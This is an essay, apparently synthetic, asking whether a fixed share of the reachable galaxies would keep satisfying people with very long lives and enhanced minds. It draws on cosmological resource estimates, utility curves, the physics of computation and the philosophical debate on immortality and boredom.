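# Would People Who Live for Eons and Enhance Their Minds Outgrow a Fixed Share of Resources?

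## The offer of a fixed share, and what makes a desire satiable

A fixed share is one proposal for dividing up the resources of space. It usually assumes that advanced AI will do the engineering that puts other stars and galaxies within practical reach, and that someone must then decide who gets what. Each person alive at that moment would receive a share that looks enormous to them but is a tiny part of the whole. The size of the share is set once and does not change with the owner's desires. Everything else stays free for other uses, about which people disagree badly. Part of the appeal is that the offer could win nearly everyone's consent before that argument begins, while using little of the total.

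The low price depends on an assumption about desire. People want food, health, company, comfort and beautiful places to live, and a civilisation that commanded galaxies could supply all of this to everybody out of its small change. On this view a person's selfish desires fill up almost at once, and the rest of the cosmos can go to the welfare of other minds without costing the shareholders anything they would miss. For people roughly as they are now, that sounds right. It is less obvious for someone who has lived a million years, thinks a thousand times faster than anyone alive today and has a mind many times the size. If that person turns out to want more, the fixed share was a bad bargain, and by design there is no second round. (A share that grew with desire would avoid this, at some cost to everyone else.)

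### How big the offer is

The expansion of the universe limits how much there is to divide. Distant galaxies recede faster and faster, and a ship that sets out too late never catches them. The stock to divide is therefore the reachable galaxies, meaning those that ships leaving now could still reach. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how many there are. It assumes small self-copying probes, each with a payload of about 30 grams, that would land on an asteroid in the target galaxy and build whatever came next from local material. At 99% of the speed of light, such probes could reach about 4.13 billion galaxies, out to roughly 13 billion light years. Launching forty probes per galaxy, to allow for collisions with dust, would use only a little over two hours of the energy from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

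The number of galaxies within reach depends heavily on travel speed, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the distance. At 80% of light speed, the number falls to 762 million, and at 50% to 116 million.

Dividing 4.13 billion galaxies equally among about 8.3 billion people gives each person half a galaxy. The Milky Way holds about 250 billion stars, by the count that Armstrong and Sandberg use. To leave room for other uses, suppose that the living divide only one percent of the galaxies. If the average galaxy holds 100 billion stars, each person still gets about half a billion of them. If the average galaxy has as many stars as the Milky Way, each person gets 1.2 billion. If probes reach only half the speed of light, each person gets about 14 million, at the lower star count. The share varies by a factor of nearly a hundred across these assumptions, but it is enormous in every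 case.

The estimate covers only bright galaxies. Including faint ones would raise the number of galaxies and lower their average size, which is a good reason to count in stars. The estimate also assumes that no other civilisation has a claim to any of these galaxies. Signals and ships from the most distant reachable galaxies could never get back here, so an owner could use one for their own life only by moving there permanently.

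Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, an essay on what humanity loses by settling space late, supposes that an average star could sustain ten billion biological humans. At that rate, one person's share of half a billion stars could support five billion billion people at once. The ratio is far larger for minds that run on computers. Bostrom assumes that future engineers could draw 10^42 operations per second of computing power from a star and that a human brain performs 10^17 or fewer, so one star could run 10^25 minds at ordinary speed. The first figure comes from a manuscript design for a machine that nobody has built, but even if it were a billion times too high, the share would still exceed one ordinary person's needs by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

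### Which desires count

"Selfish" needs some care, since many people want things that have no obvious limit and are not about themselves. Someone who wants the universe full of happy creatures will always have a use for more galaxies. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, by the philosopher Jacob Barrett, offers a useful way to sort these cases. Barrett defends the theory that something is good for a person to the extent that the person desires it. The standard objection is that people desire many things that seem to have nothing to do with their own welfare. Barrett suggests that desires differ in both their objects (what one wants) and their targets (for whose sake one wants it). A parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own.

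The saturation claim concerns desires whose target is oneself. These can involve many other people, as when someone wants to found a dynasty across a thousand worlds so as to be its founder. The claim does not cover wishes about what happens to Earth, about safety, or about how others use their stars, unless someone holds them for his own sake. It can therefore be true even if some altruists have plans that could absorb unlimited resources, but not if ordinary self-concern is also unlimited.

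### Three shapes a desire can have

A desire is satiable if some finite amount of resources meets it fully, so that more adds nothing or almost nothing. Three simple curves show the difference between adding nothing and adding almost nothing. In each, *r* is the resources a person has and *u* is how well those resources meet the person's desires.

With a hard cap, *u* rises in proportion to *r* up to some amount *c* and then stays constant: *u* = min(*r*, *c*)/*c*. Thirst works roughly this way. With a bounded curve, *u* = *r*/(*r* + *k*), where *k* is the amount that satisfies half the desire. This curve keeps rising but never exceeds 1. A logarithm, *u* = log(1 + *r*/*k*), also rises more and more slowly, but it has no ceiling. Each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount.

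In the table, one unit of resources is what a modest life costs today, *k* is one unit, *c* is ten, and logarithms are base ten. The units of *u* are arbitrary, so only the changes down each column are meaningful.

| Resources (*r*) | Hard cap | Bounded curve | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 3.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.999999 | 6.00 |

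Suppose we offer each of these people more resources. The person with the hard cap gains nothing from them and would refuse if accepting took any effort. The person with the bounded curve would accept, but would give up almost nothing in exchange, because the gain is small. At a thousand units, all the galaxies could add no more than a thousandth to the value that person already gets. The person with the logarithmic curve always wants more. Having ten times as much is as attractive to an owner of a billion stars as to an owner of one.

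Suppose someone who holds half a billion stars can stake them on a bet that would win them the entire reachable universe or return them to today's living standard. The person with the hard cap would refuse at any odds, and the person with the bounded curve would refuse unless winning were nearly certain. The person with logarithmic utility values each doubling of resources equally. Going from the roughly two kilowatts an average person uses now to the full output of half a billion Sun-like stars takes about 106 doublings, and going from there to the entire reachable universe takes another 40. This person should therefore take the bet if the chance of winning exceeds 106/146, or about 73%.

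A person with a logarithmic desire is not satiable, so they always have a motive to reopen the settlement. But the fixed share already gives them nearly three quarters of the satisfaction that the whole universe could. It therefore looks like a decent deal even for them, and only a steeper desire would make it a bad one.

It also matters where the curve bends. A bounded desire with *k* equal to a galaxy of 100 billion stars is satiable by the definition, but half a billion stars would meet only half a percent of it. The proposal therefore requires that desires not only be satiable but also level off somewhere below the size of the share.

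Diminishing returns, which both sides accept, also do not settle whether the value of resources to one person has a ceiling or how high it is. Bostrom makes the familiar observation that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means, and takes it as a sign that the value of additional resources to one person falls quickly once basic needs are met. That is probably true, but we would expect it on both the bounded curve and the logarithm, which give less for each additional unit as holdings grow. We would also expect it on the hard cap if the cap is low enough for the rich to have reached it.

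### Annual need and lifetime need

So far *r* has been a single quantity of resources, with no mention of time, but time matters for people who may live for eons. A person's annual need is the amount of resources their desires use per year, and their lifetime need is the amount their desires use over their whole life. A share is a stock that annual need draws down. If annual need stays at a constant level *a* for *T* years, lifetime need is *a* × *T*, which grows with *T* even if *a* is capped.

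Suppose a man never wants more than ten units of resources a year. Ten units will fully satisfy him in any year of his life, including the millionth. But if he goes on living, he will eventually use up any finite share, however large.

A worse problem for the proposal is that a person can need only a fixed amount each year and still gain lifetime value in proportion to his resources. If each year of life is about as good for him as the one before, twice the resources buy twice the years and twice the value. One percent of the universe divided among 8.3 billion people gives each person one part in 830 billion. That share provides most of the possible value if value grows logarithmically with resources, but only one part in 830 billion of it if value grows proportionally and the universe stays usable long enough for him to spend the rest. This seems to me the weakest point in the casual version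 of the saturation claim, because people who say their wants are modest are nearly always thinking of a year.

A person who lives forever could still have a finite lifetime need. If annual need fell by one percent every year, the total would be only a hundred times the first year's need. But after a thousand years, the person would be living on less than a hundredth of a percent of what they started with. Perhaps a mind could arrange to want that little, or to live ever more slowly, but few people would say this met their current desires.

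### Four changes that could break the assumption

A rough formula shows where the pressure could come from. Let *a* now be the yearly cost of running one ordinary human life at ordinary speed. Let *s* be the factor by which a person speeds up, *m* the factor by which the person's mind grows, and *p* the yearly cost of whatever projects the person pursues for their own sake. Then

lifetime need = *T* × (*s* × *m* × *a* + *p*).

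The formula assumes that resource use rises in proportion to speed and size, which may not be true of real computers, but it is good enough to distinguish the four changes.

Longer life raises *T*, even if nobody's character or tastes change. It requires only medicine that can stop ageing, or a mind that runs on replaceable hardware.

Speed-up raises *s*. A mind on more computing power lives through more experienced time per calendar year, so someone running a thousand times faster experiences a thousand years in one calendar year. In the formula, this takes the same resources as living a thousand years at the normal pace. Speed-up therefore uses resources sooner without using more of them per experienced year, which matters a lot if the settlement guarantees people a certain number of calendar years.

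Larger minds raise *m*. A big enough share can absorb even a trillionfold multiplier, and the margin worked out above for a single person on ordinary hardware was far greater than that. But a mind that can appreciate things no human can may also have a different curve, with a higher ceiling or none, and then we can't rely on that margin.

Bostrom raises two of these four possibilities, longer life and larger minds, in a single passage. He notes that resources could "greatly expand our mental capacities" and prolong subjective life indefinitely, and he thinks it is far from clear that the value of either must fall off sharply. If it does not, he concludes, the expected benefit of space settlement to people now alive is astronomically great, even if their chance of surviving to enjoy it is small. The same premise would make a small fixed share of the cosmos a poor deal for them. Bostrom claims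 only that nobody has shown that the returns decline, not that they stay high. This is fair, and it leaves the question open.

New ambitions raise *p* even without enhancement. An ordinary person with an ordinary lifespan could decide that he wants to rearrange a cluster of stars into a sculpture, and his yearly need would jump from kilowatts to the output of whole stars. Most people have no such wish, presumably in part because it has never been possible to fulfill. It is therefore hard to predict from their current wishes what they would want once such projects became possible.

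## How long a fixed share would last

To compare the four changes, suppose a person owns the fusion energy of one Sun-like star, about 1.2 × 10^44 joules, or roughly what the Sun radiates over ten billion years. The person starts as a mind that draws 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, and uses no other energy. The size of the share and the 20 watts are both assumptions, but Bostrom's estimates imply a similar power draw, about 38 watts per mind if the Sun's output can run 10^25 minds. The example also assumes that engineers can store the star's hydrogen and fuse it only when the owner needs it, because a star left alone radiates its energy whether or not anyone uses it.

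### Three ways to spend a star

If the person's need stays at 20 watts, the star's energy would last 6 × 10^42 seconds, or about 2 × 10^35 years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

If power use instead grows with the square of time and reaches 20 watts after the first century, it will reach 80 watts after the second and 2,000 after the tenth. With *t* in centuries, power is 20*t*² watts, and the total used by time *t* is 20*t*³/3 watt-centuries. A watt-century is about 3.2 × 10^9 joules, so the star's energy runs out when *t* is about 1.8 × 10^11, or about 2 × 10^13 years. By then the person is using power at about one six-hundredth of the Sun's output.

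Finally, suppose power use doubles every century. The total used after *t* centuries is about 20 × 2^*t*/ln 2 watt-centuries, which reaches the star's whole supply when *t* is 110, so the share lasts 11,000 years. Half of it is used in the final century, and at the end the person would be drawing as much power as seventy million Suns emit. No real machine could fuse one star's hydrogen that fast, so in practice the growth would have to stop a little earlier.

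The next table repeats the calculation, in years, for three larger shares: the half-billion stars that each living person would get from one percent of the reachable galaxies, a whole galaxy of 100 billion stars, and all 4 × 10^20 stars in the reachable galaxies.

| Power use | One star | Half a billion stars | 100 billion stars | All reachable stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 × 10^35 | 10^44 | 2 × 10^46 | 8 × 10^55 |
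| Grows with the square of time | 2 × 10^13 | 10^16 | 8 × 10^16 | 10^20 |
| Doubles every century | 11,000 | 13,900 | 14,700 | 17,900 |

For the person whose needs double, a share 100 billion times larger adds only about 3,700 years. Each doubling of the share pays for one more century, and 100 billion is only about 36.5 doublings. Changing the growth rate does much more. If needs double every thousand years, one star lasts about 107,000 years, and if they double every ten years it lasts about 1,100. The approximate formula is

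lifespan = ln(*g* × *E*/*P*)/*g*,

where *E* is the share, *P* the starting power and *g* the growth rate. The share appears only inside the logarithm, while the growth rate also divides the whole expression.

How long a share lasts therefore depends far more on how fast a person's desires grow than on the size of the share. Doubling the share doubles how long it lasts only if the person's yearly need is constant, and that person could live on one star for more than 10^25 times the present age of the universe. Needs that double every century grow about 0.7% a year, which is slow by economic standards. At 2% a year, one star lasts about 3,900 years. Minds may not want to grow at such rates, but if they did, a larger initial share could not satisfy them for long.

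### Living faster

If a person's needs stay constant, running a thousand times faster cuts the star's life to 2 × 10^32 calendar years, but the person still experiences 2 × 10^35 years. If their needs grow, the result depends on whether the growth follows experienced or calendar time. If needs double every experienced century, the person again gets 11,000 years of experience from one star, but uses it up in eleven calendar years. A settlement that expected the share to last for ages would have to deal almost at once with someone who had nothing left. If needs double every calendar century instead, running faster raises consumption at the start by about as much as ten doublings would. The share then lasts about 10,000 calendar years, in which the person experiences ten million.

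All of this assumes that a computation takes the same energy at any speed, which is least safe to assume for very efficient machines. An ordinary computer releases some heat every time it erases information. A reversible computer avoids most of that heat by keeping enough intermediate results to run each step backwards. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes 2022 work by Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, who calculated how much heat such a machine must still emit. The machine emits less heat when it runs more slowly.

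On hardware like that, a person who runs faster gets fewer years of experience from the same share. If energy per operation rises in proportion to speed, a thousandfold speed-up takes a million times the power, and the star lasts 2 × 10^29 calendar years. The person experiences 2 × 10^32 years, a thousandth of what the same star would have given at the slower pace.

How long a share lasts might also depend on temperature. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and it is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. The universe is cooling, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that the temperature of space will stop falling after about 1.4 trillion years, at a few times 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero. A joule used then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used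 now. They suggest that advanced civilisations might be asleep for this reason. They argue that reversible computing does not remove the incentive to wait, because even a reversible computer must erase information to correct errors and make fresh memory.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) dispute the benefit of waiting. They argue that computers use up order rather than energy. A machine can use any temperature difference between two bodies to erase bits, dumping the resulting disorder into the colder body instead of into empty space. One unit of order erases one bit at any date, so a civilisation loses nothing by computing early. Waiting helps only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought all of it to a single temperature.

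That last condition is easier for a shareholder to meet than for a civilisation. Bennett and colleagues picture an agent that can always enclose a little more empty space with a little more matter, but the owner of a fixed share has only the matter in the share. The owner could use it freely until the star and everything around it had reached equilibrium, and would then gain by waiting. Even if the most optimistic version is right, and sleeping through a trillion years multiplies the star's value by 10^30, a person whose needs double every century would gain only another hundred doublings, or 10,000 more years awake.

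### Getting better every year

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human values, asked in the essay *Continuous Improvement* (2009) how long a life could keep improving by a fixed percentage. In his first calculation, which is partly a joke, someone wants the greatest pleasure of each year to be 10% greater than the last year's, and needs a proportionally larger dose of the brain's signalling chemicals to feel the difference. Starting from a microgram, the dose could grow by a factor of about 10^47 before it collapsed into a black hole. At 10% a year, that takes less than 1,200 years.

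The obvious reply is that more pleasure need not require more matter. Yudkowsky considers a mind that records the intensity of a pleasure as a number in computer memory. The standard 64-bit format can hold numbers up to about 10^308, enough for nearly 7,500 years of 10% annual improvements, and a longer format would allow more. But he does not know whether storing a larger number would make anyone feel more pleasure. The economist Robin Hanson had told Yudkowsky that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. If there is no such limit, value could grow much faster than resource use, and the exponential calculations above would not apply.

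In Yudkowsky's more serious case, quality of life grows with the cube of brain size, and the person wants it to improve by 2% every year. Brain size then has to grow tenfold about every 350 years. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, so he concludes that such a life could last about 28,000 years. That figure counts all eighty tenfold steps, as if the mind began as a single atom. A human brain has about 10^26 atoms, which leaves fifty-four steps, or about 19,000 years.

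He gives two reasons why someone might need a percentage gain rather than a fixed one. People notice a change in brightness or loudness only when it is a large enough fraction of the original level, and pleasure may work the same way. A larger mind might also form larger memories, and so need still more room to store them.

The logarithmic curve, *u* = log(1 + *r*/*k*), gives a third reason, which doesn't depend on speculation about brains. If a person wants *u* to rise by the same amount *d* every year, and the logarithm is base ten, then 1 + *r*/*k* must grow exponentially, by a factor of 10^*d* each year. If *d* adds up to 0.3 per century, resources roughly double every century once *r* is much larger than *k*. The person who used up a star in 11,000 years could therefore be someone with the modest-sounding wish that each century be better than the last by the same amount.

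Equal percentage gains on this curve would use up resources far sooner. If 20 watts is both the starting level and the value of *k*, and *u* itself rises by 10% a year, the star lasts about fifty years. All the stars in the reachable galaxies would add about five more.

A person with a logarithmic desire need not follow this schedule. They could draw 20 watts forever and be equally satisfied every year. The share runs out because each year must improve on the one before. If satisfaction has an upper limit, equal yearly gains eventually become impossible with any amount of resources, so a larger share would not help.

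### The ceilings on growth

The laws of physics rule out exponential growth in the long run, however resources are divided. Nothing travels faster than light, so in time *t* a civilisation can reach at most a sphere of radius *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* gives the volume through which information can spread as about (*ct*)³. Between its ten-thousandth and twenty-thousandth year, an expanding civilisation could increase its volume eightfold, while a person whose needs double every century would come to need about 10^30 times as much.

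The middle schedule in the example, with power use growing as the square of time, is about the fastest growth that expansion at light speed could sustain. Total energy use would then grow as the cube of time, as would the volume of space reached. Thinking faster would not speed up the expansion, so someone whose mind ran a thousand times faster than normal would experience a thousand years for each light-year of new territory.

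Even cubic growth must end at the edge of the reachable galaxies. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman calculate the most energy anyone could ever gather in one place. They imagine machines that spread outward at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Machines that go more than halfway to the horizon, the distance beyond which a signal sent now could never reach us, cannot get energy home. The expansion of space also weakens the beams on the way. The maximum is about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, one sixty-fourth of the energy now within the horizon.

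If one person owned all of that, and that person's needs doubled every century, it would last about 18,800 years. If all 8.3 billion people now alive shared it equally, and their needs grew at the same rate, it would last about 15,500 years. So if desires grew exponentially, a promise to let everyone's share grow with their desires would fail at about the same time as a large fixed share would stop being enough.

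Krauss and Starkman also divide the energy by the minimum needed to process one bit at the final temperature of space, which gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the whole future. They note that computing power has doubled about every eighteen months, and that no civilisation could sustain this rate for more than 600 years.

Storage is also limited. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster of galaxies with a mass of 10^43 kilograms could hold about 10^69 bits in practice. Suppose the memories of one human lifetime take 10^15 bits. A mind that added that much every century would take 10^56 years to fill the supercluster. If its memory instead started at 10^15 bits and doubled every century, it would fill the supercluster in about 18,000 years.

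### Whether any share could last forever

So far every share has run out eventually, even for the person with constant needs. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time without end* (1979) that this need not happen. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of. A copy of a living creature built to work at half the temperature would then have the same experiences at half the speed. It would use a quarter of the power, so each experience would take half as much energy. A mind that kept getting colder and slower could get more and more experience from each unit of energy.

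Cooling alone does not work, because the heat a creature produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the heat it can radiate falls with the cube. Below some temperature, it would overheat. Dyson's solution is for the creature to hibernate, waking for a shrinking fraction of the time and continuing to shed heat while it sleeps. If temperature and the waking fraction both fall as *t*^-α, experience per year falls as *t*^-2α and energy use per year as *t*^-3α. For any α between 1/3 and 1/2, total experience over all time is infinite and total energy use is finite.

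Dyson calculates that a society as complex as the present human species could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours. By his figures, one person would need about 6 × 10^20 joules, close to what the world economy uses in a year. But life would have to keep slowing down. In his worked case, where α is 3/8, experienced time grows only as the fourth root of the age of the universe, so ten times as much experience takes ten thousand times as long.

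In 2000, Krauss and Starkman raised several objections to the scheme in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. The most important rests on the discovery that cosmic expansion is accelerating. If the cause is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never thins out, then space has a permanent minimum temperature. No creature can cool below it without using energy for refrigeration. Each moment of experience then requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of moments.

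Their other objections do not depend on the acceleration. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, and every clock eventually breaks, when nobody would be awake to repair it. A creature with finite memory must also erase old records to make room for new ones, and erasure releases heat. A finite system also has a gap between its lowest energy state and the next one, so once it is cold enough it can no longer process information. They conclude that no finite system can compute forever, though they put the limits beyond 10^50 to 10^100 years.

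In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) agreed that the argument about energy gaps holds for digital life, which stores information in discrete states. But he denied that it holds for analog life, such as an imaginary cloud of charged dust grains that expands as it cools, because the number of states open to each grain keeps growing. He added that his opponents had not conceded. His reply does not solve the problem of the minimum temperature, however, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites a later remark by Dyson to support the point that his original scheme fails if the acceleration continues.

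Whether the universe's expansion keeps accelerating in the same way depends on the nature of dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. Freese and Kinney show in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that if the density of dark energy slowly falls, the minimum temperature can fall fast enough for Dyson's strategy to work. They also dispute the argument about energy gaps, because a growing horizon keeps making lower energy states available, but they call this reasoning speculative. The case against endless life is strongest if dark energy is a true cosmological constant, with a density that never changes.

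If Dyson is right, a tiny fraction of a star is enough for endless life, and a larger share would not lengthen it. If Krauss and Starkman are right, no share is enough, so wanting to live forever is no reason to prefer one share over another, though wanting as many years as possible is. At the final temperature of space, one star could run an ordinary mind for at most about 10^72 experienced years, assuming the mind performs the 10^17 operations a second that Bostrom allows for a brain and each operation erases one bit. Matter itself may not last that long. Bennett and colleagues cite a lower limit of about 10^29 years for the lifetime of the proton, and nobody knows how far the true figure lies above it.

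Memory is a harder constraint than energy. Even in the universes where Freese and Kinney find that life can go on indefinitely, a finite system can store only a finite number of memories, and they conclude that "any individual is doomed to mortality." Dyson thought it hardly worthwhile to be immortal if one had to erase every trace of one's origins to make room for new experience. He hoped analog memory would avoid this. For example, information could be recorded in the angle between two stars, which later observers could measure more and more precisely as the universe expanded. But the capacity of such a memory grows only with the logarithm of time, so an immortal with a fixed share could keep adding memories, but more and more slowly.

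## The argument that a very long life uses up its desires

In all of these calculations, the owner of the share keeps wanting things until the resources run out. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the wanting would stop first. His essay *The Makropulos Case* takes its example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a sixteenth-century emperor's physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. At 342, she has, in Williams's telling, had the body of a 42-year-old for 300 years. She is bored, cold and indifferent, singing and silence have become the same to her, and she refuses another dose and dies.

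(The play makes her 337, as Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, point out. Williams was 42 himself when he gave the lecture.)

Williams granted that death is an evil, but he claimed that endless life would be intolerable. He thought no elixir could fix this, because the problem was having a human character at all.

### Desires that give a reason to go on

Williams divides desires into two kinds. A conditional desire makes sense only if one is going to be alive anyway. Someone who wants to die may still want painkillers in the meantime, but wanting them is no reason to stay alive. A categorical desire, which might be to finish a novel or raise a child, gives a person a reason to go on living. People with such desires usually don't ask whether to go on. Makropulos presumably still wants to be warm and fed, but she has no categorical desires left.

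Williams thinks this would happen to anyone, because of what it is to have a character. As Greene (2017) explains in *Value in Very Long Lives*, Williams identifies a person's character with the experiences that have made up her life and those she is disposed to seek out. Both sets are finite. If her character stays the same for long enough, she will have had every kind of experience that could mean anything to her, and after that she can only repeat those experiences.

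A person might avoid running out of desires by becoming someone with different interests. Williams sets two conditions on a future worth wanting. The person who survives must be the same person, and her future life must answer to the aims that now make her want to survive. A series of separate lives, with her memory wiped between them, fails the second condition. Someone with lively desires would exist in ten thousand years, but that would not give the woman choosing today what she hoped to get by living so long. So she can keep her character and end up bored, or lose it and have no stake of her own in that future.

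The argument does not depend on living forever. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler made this point in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), and an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains that a limited stock of desires runs out after some finite time, whether that is 342 years or 3,420,000. The argument therefore also applies to people who live for eons and eventually die.

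### What running out would save

If Williams is right, a person's character limits *T*, the number of years for which they want to use anything. Suppose the limit is a million years and the person uses today's average of two kilowatts throughout. They would use 6 × 10^16 joules in total, which the Sun gives off in less than a billionth of a second, so half a billion stars would be far more than enough. Running the person's mind faster would not change the total, since boredom presumably depends on experienced time. A person running at a thousand times normal speed would reach Makropulos's age in about four months.

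However, Williams's argument limits only how many projects a person can care about, and a single project can take a lot of resources. The man who wants to make a sculpture out of stars might do it once, tire of sculpture for good, and have used up his whole share. The argument therefore supports a fixed share being enough only if we also assume that the share can cover each project. That assumption seems safe for most people today.

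Being bored is also different from being satisfied. More resources would add nothing to Makropulos's life or to the life of a person whose desires are already met, but Makropulos is miserable. Her indifference to wealth depends on its being unable to buy a way out of that misery. If it could, she would have a strong reason to want more.

### Pleasures that come back

In *The (un)desirability of immortality*, a survey of the literature that Williams started, Pereira and Timmerman write that most people think the best life they could lead would be an immortal one. Philosophers who disagree are called "immortality curmudgeons". Their most persistent critic is John Martin Fischer, who replied to Williams in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) and was still arguing against their view in *Why Immortality Could Be Good* (2024).

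Fischer distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that he can do it has no reason to prove it again. Good food, music, sex and meditation are repeatable, because people return to them all their lives and enjoy them each time. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises Fischer as saying that people should not repeat these pleasures mechanically, but space them in a suitable pattern over time. Given such a pattern, he sees no reason why they should ever wear out, and he thinks Williams assumed that all pleasures are self-exhausting.

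Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Corliss Lamont, who had drunk water for sixty-two years and still loved it. The example is weaker than it looks, because thirst is a clear case of a conditional desire, and Williams never denied that bored people still enjoy a drink. Fischer needs repeatable pleasures that also give a reason to stay alive. His better example is a life with some good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month, forever. He agrees that this life lacks much of what people care about, including love, friendship and achievement. He claims only that the person living it would have some reason to prefer it to dying, which seems hard to deny.

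A life that runs on pleasures like these needs the same amount of energy every year. At two kilowatts, the energy of a single star would last about 2 × 10^33 years, so a fixed share would be enough for any period we can imagine. But Fischer's person always benefits from more years, because each further century is about as good as the last. A fixed share therefore gives him only a tiny fraction of the value he could get from the whole universe. Williams's bored immortal would leave nearly all of the share unused, while Fischer's contented one could use every star in it, though very slowly.

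### Projects without an end

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also argue that a person would not run out of projects aimed at something beyond their own experience, such as curing diseases, understanding physics, or writing and reading novels. They think people who expect such projects to run out are imagining a library with a fixed number of books. A reader with infinite time would finish that library, but real libraries keep growing. Someone who reads two novels a week reads a million in a little under ten thousand years. If other people write at least 104 novels a year that are worth reading, the number left to read never falls.

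Their example of disease is less convincing. They doubt that medicine will ever catch up with new viruses, but a civilisation able to settle other galaxies and stop ageing might well manage it. They concede that there could be a finite amount to learn about the fundamental laws of nature, but reply that applying the laws would still be interesting.

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan raises a worry that would remain even if the library kept growing. He grants that after a million years of mathematics there would still be unsolved problems, but he thinks the mathematician would not care about them, because they would be new only in ways that no longer engaged her. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin respond that this treats a painting or a friendship as a source of information, which a person can use up. Nobody says that he has had many friends and has got what there is to get out of them. This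 response is persuasive about friendship but less so about mathematics, where finding something out is a large part of the point.

Some endless projects need far more resources than others. Reading needs almost none. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a scientist who lives to discover the workings of the universe, and she might need only a desk, or she might need instruments that consume stars. The same essay lists love, friendship and personal improvement among the desires that philosophers have called inexhaustible. Of these, improvement is the most likely to exhaust a fixed share, since a wish for steady improvement can use up a star in about 11,000 years, though it would prevent boredom during that time.

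Some of these projects are also not selfish, so the claim about selfish desires does not cover them. A doctor's desire to cure a disease for the patients' sake is not evidence that selfish desires are hard to satisfy, but a desire to be the one who cures it is.

### Forgetting

Greene accepts that repetition is boring but denies that a long life has to feel repetitive. He argues that people get bored because they remember having done something before. A diner who has no memory of an earlier visit can enjoy the same dish as if for the first time. Greene thinks Williams is wrong to describe a world of immortals as "learning nothing and forgetting nothing", since living longer doesn't by itself improve memory. Greene's preferred immortal has a memory like ours, which is fairly accurate about the recent past and slowly fades further back. If this person has more varied experiences than their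 memory can hold, no moment ever feels like a repeat, even in an infinite life. He suggests keeping very similar experiences at least a few hundred years apart.

Forgetting greatly reduces how much novelty a person needs. Someone who reads two novels a week and forgets each one after three hundred years would need only about 31,000 books, however long they lived.

Forgetting also caps the size of the mind. Greene credits an editor of the journal with observing that an infinite memory would probably need an infinitely large brain. A person who keeps every memory therefore needs more resources each year, though the need grows slowly, while a person who lets old memories go can stay the same size. Forgetting itself takes almost no energy. If a lifetime's memories again take up 10^15 bits, erasing them at the present temperature of space needs at least 3 × 10^-8 joules, compared with 6 × 10^10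 joules to run a 20-watt mind for a century.

Dyson, who hoped to avoid erasing the past, would not have liked this arrangement. It also does not clearly meet Williams's second condition, because a person deciding today would be securing a future for someone who remembers nothing of her. Greene answers that people already live this way, since most adults have forgotten the details of their early childhood and do not feel that their lives belong to somebody else. But people who live eighty years usually have photographs and siblings to fill the gaps, and someone who lives for eons might not.

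Greene also has a more general argument. Doctors treat anxiety and depression with drugs that alter the brain, and nobody thinks the patient becomes a different person. If mental states depend on physical states, and future technology can adjust any of these, then someone who thinks boredom inescapable must show that a person needs the brain states behind it to remain the same person over time. Greene finds no successful argument for this, in Williams or elsewhere. A treatment for boredom would presumably use very few resources, so the annual need would again stay flat.

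### Who gets bored

Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa question whether a long life causes the kind of boredom Williams describes. In *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009), they distinguish situational boredom, such as boredom with a dull lecture, which ends when the lecture does, from habitual boredom, a lasting lack of interest in things generally. Williams's argument depends on habitual boredom. They argue that this is better understood as a trait of certain people than as something that builds up with repetition, and that Williams therefore gives no good reason to think every immortal would suffer from it. Psychologists do study boredom proneness as a trait that varies between people, and some people are already very prone to boredom at nineteen.

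All of this evidence comes from people who have lived for a century at most, and a trait could look stable over eighty years and still shift over eighty thousand. But Williams has no better evidence, since his only case is a character in a play. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find it implausible that three hundred years would exhaust anyone's interests, and they cite the philosopher Connie Rosati, who observes that some people find nearly everything interesting while others are content with very little. Thomas Nagel, who could not imagine tiring of life, wondered whether Williams was just more easily bored.

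*Immortality and Meaning* (2009) proposes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. That seems right about the strong claims that every long life must become boring or that any sensible person would enjoy one. Gorman defends a weaker thesis on Williams's behalf, that some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

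A planner could design a settlement despite this uncertainty. Suppose that 99% of people eventually lose interest and 1% carry on happily with meals, music and novels. The 1% would still have flat annual needs, and a share large enough to meet them would be tiny by cosmic standards. It would therefore be a mistake to cut everyone's share because of Gorman's odds. The odds matter more for people whose lasting desires require far more resources, and we cannot infer from arguments about boredom how many such people there would be.

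### If time were not scarce

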